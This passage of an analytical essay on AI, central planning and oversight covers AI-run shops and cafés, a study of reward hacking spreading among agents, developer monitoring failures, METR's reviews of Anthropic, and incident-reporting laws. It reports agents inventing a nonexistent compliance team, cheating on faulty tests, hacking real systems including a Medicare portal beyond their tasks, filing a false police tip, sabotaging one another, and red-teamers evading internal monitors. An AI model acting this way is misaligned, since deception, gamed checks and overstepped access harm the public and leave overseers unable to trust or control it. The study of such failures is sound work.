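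People also have reasons to mislead a central buyer. A ward that needs 800 boxes of gloves may ask for 1,000 because it ran short last year, and an AI trained on requests will learn that the ward needs 1,000. Economists have found that a planner usually has to let people benefit from their private information to get honest reports. Faster computers do not remove that need. Direct observation can reduce it, for instance if scanners count the gloves, but then staff work under closer surveillance and may learn to manipulate the counts. OGAS would have had the same problem with any mill that hid a reserve of steel. Albania's bidders will have a strong incentive to write whatever they expect to score well.

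A third objection, which Adams had already raised against Beer, is that people disagree about goals. A hospital may want the safest gloves, the finance ministry the cheapest, and a town with a glove factory the local ones, and perfect data would not settle whose preference should win. Hayek made this point in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), arguing that planning requires far more agreement about ends than a free society has, so planners end up imposing their own. This objection would hold even if AI fully overcame the one about knowledge, so it seems the strongest of the three.

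### When institutions stop needing people

A central authority that knows everything might serve people well if it had to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that elections and laws are only part of what makes institutions serve people. Governments and companies also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and customers, and if an institution treats them badly enough, they strike, emigrate, stop buying or refuse to obey.

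AI can remove that dependence step by step. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and governments replace officials because software is cheaper. This can happen without any AI seeking power or anyone planning the result. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, people have less money to spend and pay less tax, so companies and governments have less reason to attend to them. The changes reinforce one another because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence the laws and culture that might otherwise have slowed the process.

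The strike by Chile's truck owners shows how much power this dependence can give people. A government with enough self-driving trucks could have ignored the strike. That may appeal to anyone who sympathises with Allende, but the next government could have ignored its opponents in the same way. Dependence also protects people very unequally. In 1972, truck owners had a great deal of leverage and the unemployed had almost none.

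States that live on oil offer a partial precedent, because they can pay their police and officials without taxing the public much, and many of them are autocracies. Norway is an exception, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and it stayed one. This suggests that democratic institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, though Norway still needed its people's work. Pensioners also count against the argument, since democracies treat many of them generously without needing their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in countries where most people still work and expect to grow old. Nobody has seen what happens when hardly anyone's work is needed, so the argument remains a forecast, but its mechanism is plausible and does not require anyone to behave unusually badly.

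Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain why a head office might no longer need to leave decisions to the people on the spot. Kulveit and colleagues add an explanation, missing from that account, of why it might also stop needing to care what those people think.

### How fast, and whether people should allow it

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect a slower change. They accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep growing quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think how quickly people and organisations adapt will determine when its effects arrive. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They want societies to use the time to reform their institutions and become more resilient.

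Albania fits their view rather well. The models available in late 2026 could compare a bid with a list of requirements, but the country still lacked a procurement system, settled rules on liability and trained staff. The most concrete part of Rama's plan, checking companies against public registers, is also the easiest to verify. Choosing what a hospital should buy is much more open-ended.

Even if adoption is slow, decisions can still move to the centre. A country could take twenty years to move them there and still find them very hard to move back. Authority can also move faster than technology. Rama acquired formal responsibility for an AI ministry one day after announcing it, long before the ministry had anything to do. Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree that this is a reason to reform institutions early.

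Later that November, leaders of AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever give decision-making power to AI much more capable than they are. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe that humanity will do so and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

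Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. None of the three leaders publicly defended handing government over to AI, and their public statements differed less than the headlines suggested. All three companies compete with one another, so their leaders had commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

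The most useful idea to come out of the dispute was Amodei's distinction between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction works well for cars, because the passenger chooses the destination and can get out, but less well for procurement. Ranking four bids to resurface a road is clearly a task. If the same software ranks the bids for every road, school and hospital in the country, and helps write the specifications, it has a large influence on how the state spends its money, even though each piece of work still looks like a task to the official who approves it.

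## Businesses and teams run by AI agents

Under Albania's plan, an official will still sign every contract. Since 2025, some AI companies have gone further and let AI agents run tiny businesses, where they set prices, choose suppliers, interview staff and manage one another. People have often had to rescue these businesses. But in some of them, AI agents held both the operating and the managing positions in Beer's model, so we can ask whether the managing agent checked anything.

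### One agent and a refrigerator

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic's model Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claude, also acted as the wholesaler.

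The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email Andon Labs, change prices and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes, it sold the cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

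Claudius's discounts are its most interesting failure from a cybernetic point of view. An employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Unlike Robodebt's managers, who had kept complaints from changing the rule that caused them, Claudius accepted the complaint but did not sustain the correction.

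On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what caused this. It worried that if many businesses used agents built on similar models, the agents might all go wrong for similar reasons.

### A chief executive with the same weaknesses

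Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the months that followed, when the shop used newer versions of Claude and expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a human had to approve each purchase. Anthropic also required it to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices and promised waits increased, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic remarked that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

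Claudius also got a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which as chief executive could set targets and approve all financial decisions. In Beer's terms, Cash was System 3, the manager of day-to-day operations. One of its main jobs was to stop Claudius from giving things away.

Under Cash, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Suppose an item costs the shop $12 and sells for $20 (these figures are invented). A 25 percent discount leaves a profit of $3, whereas a full refund to a customer who keeps the item loses $12. A shop can therefore cut its discounts sharply and still end up poorer if refunds rise. Anthropic does not report how much the refunds cost, but it suspected that the business had become profitable despite its chief executive.

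Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, or roughly one in nine. Some of the requests it granted probably deserved approval. Still, this seems to illustrate the difference between intrinsic and effective variety, since Cash could have refused any request but seldom did.

It was no better at catching other mistakes. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a staff member told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and again a human objected. Some nights Cash and Claudius talked until morning about "eternal transcendence", a conversation that a manager with different habits might have ended.

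Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. It suspects that training the model to be helpful made both agents behave like a friend who wants to be nice. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, because nobody tried a human chief executive or one built on another company's model, and the models, tools and procedures all changed over the same months. Customers' behavior also changed, as employees grew tired of pestering Claudius for deals.

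A third agent, Clothius, which designed and sold custom merchandise, did better than Cash. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a clearly separate job. In this shop, at least, dividing the work helped more than adding a level of management.

Anthropic later lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. They persuaded it to give away its entire inventory, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

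### An invented compliance officer

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven AI-run vending machines at several companies. The machines used six different models and had sold just over $14,000 worth of goods. None had made a meaningful profit, although Andon's staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

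Andon also describes a group in which a chief executive agent supervised two operations agents for months. Neither ever tried to overrule or sidestep it. That is reassuring if the fear is that AI agents will seize power from one another, but it also means that neither resisted bad decisions by the chief executive. When Andon's staff were slow to process some refunds, a chief executive agent wrote page after page about a "nuclear" payment crisis in its "empire". Beer wanted an alarm to tell the next level where the trouble was, which these messages mostly failed to do.

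When one of Andon's founders asked who made sure that an agent's prices were fair, the agent replied that a pricing team, including a compliance officer, reviewed every change. No such team existed, but when he asked for the members' names, the agent made up four. This incident has the most worrying implications for oversight, because an inspector who relied on the agent's description of its own controls would have given the shop a good report.

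Andon uses its own AI overseers. To save money, it has them read only short stretches of messages, so they often cannot tell whether an agent's statement is true. Andon therefore has another model read much longer stretches afterwards. People can still look at almost every customer conversation, but only because the network is small.

### Shops with human staff

In April 2026 Andon opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, reported rising revenue after 13 days but warned that novelty would bring people in only once. Slashdot relates that by September the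 shop was losing money fast and a visitor from the news site SFGATE found no customers there.

Luna interviewed and chose its employees, but Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", which the company qualified with "For now."

That promise came up in August, when one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Pandey (2026) adds in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. The worker therefore had an identifiable employer to hold responsible. But almost any manager would have agreed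 with this dismissal, so it is poor evidence that the reviewers would overrule Luna in a harder case.

An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, runs Andon's café in Stockholm, which also opened in April. Mona arranged electricity, internet, permits and suppliers, and advertised for staff. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees. By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Andon blamed the context window, because Mona can't take an old order into account once it drops out of the window.

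The baristas became the most effective check on Mona, the AI running the café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's story that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The staff also displayed Mona's stranger purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. They could refuse to cook the eggs because Mona relied on them for physical work, but they had no authority over what it ordered next.

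In November the café was still not making a profit. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

New cafés run by people often lose money too, and Andon had no human-run café for comparison. But AI-run businesses have also done poorly in other trials. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets AI models devise and run real online businesses. The fifteen businesses it listed in December 2026 had made twelve sales in total, and all fifteen had lost money, for a combined loss of $2,742. In CEO-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a software company for 500 days, only three models finished with more than their starting $1 million. The Decoder contrasts this with agents' rapid improvement at individual tasks.

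### How cheating spreads among agents

All these businesses had few agents, so we can learn little from them about what happens when hundreds work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the plan and predictions for each before running it. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work properly.

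Every agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests. An honest agent could submit correct work and fail, or stop and report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted that work.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
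|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump to 94 percent is far too large to be explained by the experiments' design. The habit also carried over in one experiment, where agents went on to a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen none. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

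Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label made such a difference to copying. Agents may also learn from the record a method that works, which would explain why many copied a cheat that a reviewer had just rejected. Both explanations are probably true. Punishing a cheat shows agents that it isn't permitted, but they can still learn the method if the organisation leaves it in files that everyone can read.

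To see how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Apart from those next to the planted cheat, agents were not randomly assigned a cheating neighbour, so some of this gap may have other causes. In a separate experiment with large and small teams and nothing in the record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated, so size alone does not explain the cheating.

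Warnings from honest agents helped if the cheat had no official approval. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had accepted. Robodebt's critics faced a similar problem after the Ombudsman endorsed the scheme's rules.

About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna (not the shopkeeper of the same name). The effect appeared in every OpenAI model in the study, though its size varied. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so this result doesn't show that Claude models in general are immune.

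### One model at every level

Suppose a textile company has one copy of a model run each mill, another copy coordinate the mills, and another manage operations. The company would look like any other viable system on Beer's diagram, but it would differ from a company run by people in several ways.

Copies of an AI agent tend to make the same choice at the same time. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents working on a computer game independently picked the same name for their part of the project. That was harmless, but when agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. This is the hoarding that Beer's System 2 was supposed to damp, and it is worse among copies because none of them waits. In Ashby's terms, thirty copies in the same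 situation can do more work than one, but they add very little variety.

Sharing a model did not make agents cooperate, either. Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions for the same piece of software, and the copies began to sabotage one another with every model it tested. With its Mythos 5 model, 98 percent of these conflicts ended in a truce, while with two older models most ended by force or did not end. Appointing one agent as chief executive of a larger software team made little difference to the result.

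Groups of agents can also fail to use facts that only one member knows. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options. The information they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and each agent also knew something the others did not. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models between 17 and 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge can therefore persist in an organisation made entirely of software, even when its members can message one another instantly.

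A model can sometimes check a copy of itself. In the experiment with an AI reviewer, Vaid used the same model as reviewer and worker, and the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The model could recognise a violation, and whether it committed one depended on its role and what it had just read. Cash had a harder job than the reviewer, which compared a piece of work with a written rule. Cash had to judge how generous to be with a disappointed customer, which was also where Claudius was weakest. Neither Claudius nor Cash thought of the law on onions. A manager that runs on the same model as its workers may be adequate for enforcing clear rules but close to useless against mistakes that the model does not recognise as mistakes.

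Beer's alarm would not catch a mill that cheats on its quality tests, because it sounds when a mill's figures are bad and cheating makes them look good. If another mill notices the cheating and reports it, the report has to arrive before the coordinating unit marks the work as accepted and shows it to everyone else. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. In the textile company, somebody outside the mills would have to write those tests, preferably not another copy of the agent running the mills.

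It is hard to judge from a small shop and a set of programming problems how much of this would hold in a ministry or a large company. Customers of Anthropic's shop were trying to trick the shopkeeper for fun, and a mistake cost a few dollars. A large institution would have lawyers, auditors and probably models from several suppliers, as well as far more shared records and more messages than anyone could read. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used problems that honest work could not solve, which are unusual in ordinary jobs. Even then, the result depended heavily on the problem, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second one the networks tried. But institutions do sometimes set targets that honest work cannot meet. For example, Robodebt's savings were in the budget before anyone had established that the debts existed.

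## Outside checks on AI developers

Vaid's results suggest that somebody outside a team of agents should test its work. This is hardest to arrange at the companies that make the agents. Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models, so their operations and some of their supervision depend on the products they sell. If a model misbehaves, the company's own monitoring might catch it, or its safety policy might hold the model back. Outside checks come from evaluators, whom the company invites in, and from the state.

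### Monitoring from the inside

Anthropic had trouble finding out what its models had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of hacking skill in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it broke into real organisations' systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, found three such incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In these they found a fourth incident, from January.

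Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is some evidence that it worked. But Anthropic already knew about those four, and Claude may have overlooked others, as the shop's chief executive agent overlooked the law on onions. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months and came to light because an outsider was about to see the records.

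Outsiders have also tested the companies' monitoring by trying to evade it. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises published in 2026. In one, a METR employee tried to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In the other, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

Company policy is the next check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's case that catastrophic risk from its models is low. One section is Claude's review of the argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. The company wrote the policy, gathers the evidence and decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

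### Safe because limited

METR published its opinion of the misalignment argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

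The reason the risk was judged to be low matters more than the judgment itself. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the assessment can be accurate and still be no guide to stronger models, so somebody has to repeat it for each one. The time available to do this depends on how quickly stronger models arrive.

METR had given a similarly divided opinion in the spring about the risk that AI would automate research. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that the company's February report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other faults, the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because it had tested the model itself, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR could run its tests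 because the model had already been released. For an unreleased model, an evaluator may have little evidence besides what the company supplies.

### Twice as fast, with most of the best evidence missing

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms of the next assessment, which was about unreleased models. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for the models and internal figures on training, and let it interview researchers. This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the models. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

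Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. The progress of those nineteen months would take nine and a half months at double the speed, about fifteen at 1.3 times, and about six at 3 times. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase, while Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the doubling, which is the figure most readers will remember.

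Much of the reasoning behind the doubling is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public part relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks. It gives a speed-up of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

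Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and added that the details were commercially sensitive. Safety and commercial motives both favor redaction, so outsiders can't tell how much each one counted. The safety reason is still serious, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the details could add to the danger.

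This is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't rule out showing it in confidence to somebody with public authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but wants Congress to subpoena the company and read the unredacted version. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The Robodebt Royal Commission had a similar power to demand evidence, but METR does not.

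### What a reviewer can still establish

A reviewer who has seen a company's private evidence can compare it with what the company tells the public, and this was probably METR's most useful contribution. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that it seemed plausible the company did exceed a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

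The wording mattered because of the policy's threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read the policy and thought the company had crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that outside review helped prompt the statement, but Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

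A reviewer can't easily notice records that never arrive. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how researchers from Redwood Research and METR investigated an attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigators had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and the AI agents that helped analyse them repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were overconfident. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. If the company had supplied only the first set of data, the investigators might have published a milder report in good faith.

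Control over publication causes a different problem, because a company can block reviews that make it look bad. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole October review. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews on such terms, four of them damning, and the company blocks three of the four. The public would read seven reviews, six of them favourable, and think well of the company. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and METR changed none of its conclusions, although the review was unflattering. This counts in the company's favour, but readers can't tell from it what would happen to a worse review.

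The November terms were better in this respect, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers at least knew roughly where the gap was. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, takes a similar approach to the safety documents that developers must publish, though not to a report by METR. A developer may remove trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the removal as far as it can and keep the original for five years.

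METR also depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledges that they supply it with tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. METR has published criticisms that make it hard to call it deferential, but a company that disliked them could choose not to invite it back.

### Eighty-three days

Officials received warnings about Robodebt and ignored them. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in the summer of 2026, nobody warned the government for nearly three months.

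Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

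| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
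| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It took four more weeks to write to Australia, and sent the email to an inbox meant for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said in the email that it had no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

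The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), which adds that the incident may have affected three other government systems. Albanese's officials accounted for nine of the 92 days. They spent some of that time checking that the report was genuine, which seems reasonable given that it was an email from a stranger about a server vulnerability.

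In the other, smaller case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less powerful models, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in an account of unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable". The spam label probably prevented any harm, but it also meant the police had no reason to ask where the tip came from, so the warning had to come from Anthropic.

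### When the state finds out

Governments can test AI models themselves, as the United Kingdom does, but a test can cause the kind of accident it is meant to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The Institute itself published a report of the incident on 4 August and has stopped giving models internet access as standard in these tests.

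Most governments have no such institute and depend on developers to tell them, which some American states now require. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Cybersyn's timed alarms are a useful comparison.

| | Cybersyn, as designed | California | New York |
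|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The computer detects a real change in a plant's figures | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | The developer's own knowledge of an incident |
| Time allowed | A recovery time agreed for each measure | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who hears next | The next level of management | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | The state |
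| What follows | That level can step in to help | A penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report | A penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation |

A developer can meet the American deadlines by sending a report, even if the fault remains, whereas Beer's deadline was for fixing the fault. California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services share what it learns with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and requires it to publish an anonymised summary each year. The law does not give the office power to order a repair or switch a model off.

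The Medicare breach shows that these deadlines could shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had written to Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. With a 15-day deadline, it would have arrived by 27 August, after 69 days. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know, or had not recorded, what its agent had done. Anthropic's January incident is a more extreme example, since a company that discovers an incident after seven months and reports it the next morning would meet either deadline.

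Even this gives the laws too much credit, because California's was already in force in June and probably didn't require the breach to be reported. A "critical safety incident" under that law generally has to involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. An agent copying some files from a statistics portal doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a false tip about a murder. Any report would also have gone to a California office that has no duty to notify the Australian government.

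Under a narrow definition, the office would hear only about injuries and near-catastrophes. It would have little chance to learn from cases in which the damage happened to be small, and serious accidents often follow minor ones. The argument for a narrow definition is that developers run billions of tests, and if they had to report every odd action, the office would soon ignore the reports, as managers ignore an alarm that sounds after every bad day. That argument doesn't apply to the Medicare breach, which was hardly an everyday oddity.

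### A clock that nobody starts

In Cybersyn's design, a program checked each plant's figures every day, whether or not the plant's manager suspected a problem, so the manager did not decide when the time allowed for fixing a problem began. A fault in a measured quantity could therefore stay hidden for a few days at most, even with a slow computer.

American reporting deadlines start only when the developer discovers the accident. Suppose two companies have the same accident on 1 March. One searches its logs every week, finds the accident on 8 March and reports it by 11 March. The other searches twice a year, finds it on 1 September and reports it by 4 September. Both have met New York's deadline, but the second has spent much less on searching. A company that searches harder will also find and report more accidents, which will make it look worse. The deadline therefore gives companies a reason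 to search less, though few would deliberately avoid looking, since an accident is more embarrassing if a newspaper finds it first.

California's law provides one way around this by letting members of the public also report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. This helps when the victim notices the incident, but Services Australia had not noticed anything by the time OpenAI wrote to it, and the Philadelphia police had filed their only evidence as spam.

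Illinois's new law, SB 315, is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will take place whether or not anyone has discovered a problem. An auditor could ask, for example, why an incident in January went unnoticed until August. How useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors can see. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own written policy, they may never examine the logs.

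Auditors could not read all 481 million transcripts themselves. If each of Anthropic's four incidents had filled a single transcript, a random sample of one million would have had less than a one percent chance of including any of them. Auditors would learn more by testing the company's search. They could hide some known incidents among the transcripts, then measure how many the search finds and how long it takes.

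## Designs for recursive oversight of AI agents

In recursive oversight, every level that oversees others is also overseen, either by a further level or by the people it governs. For example, if an auditor tests a company's checkers by hiding known incidents among its transcripts, somebody must also check the auditor. Several recent proposals take this idea from Beer and apply it to AI agents, though most have not been implemented.

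### What the CASE framework adds to Beer

*The CASE Framework*, published in August 2026, is the most detailed of these proposals. It divides the oversight of AI agents into four problems and applies an older discipline to each. It uses control theory for single agents, the theory of complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, and cybernetics for the people who supervise them. For the fleet as a whole, it uses the engineering methods that keep large websites running.

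The framework turns Ashby's law into a condition that a company must meet before it deploys its agents:

V(people) × G ≥ V(agents)

Adequate oversight requires V(people) × G ≥ V(agents), where V(people) is the variety that human supervisors can handle, G is the factor by which their tools multiply it, and V(agents) is the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. If agents make 10,000 decisions a day and the staff can examine 200 properly, G must be at least 50. The number of decisions is only a stand-in for variety, which is hard to estimate. Most of G comes from other AI systems that sort the decisions and pass on the exceptions. If those systems miss a bad decision, the staff won't see it, however large G is.

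"Federated supervision" applies recursion by having each team run a complete oversight loop for its own agents within limits that the company sets. The alarm channel skips every tier and pages an accountable executive. This is faster than Cybersyn's level-by-level alarm but gives lower levels no chance to fix a problem first, so it suits emergencies better than ordinary periods of poor performance.

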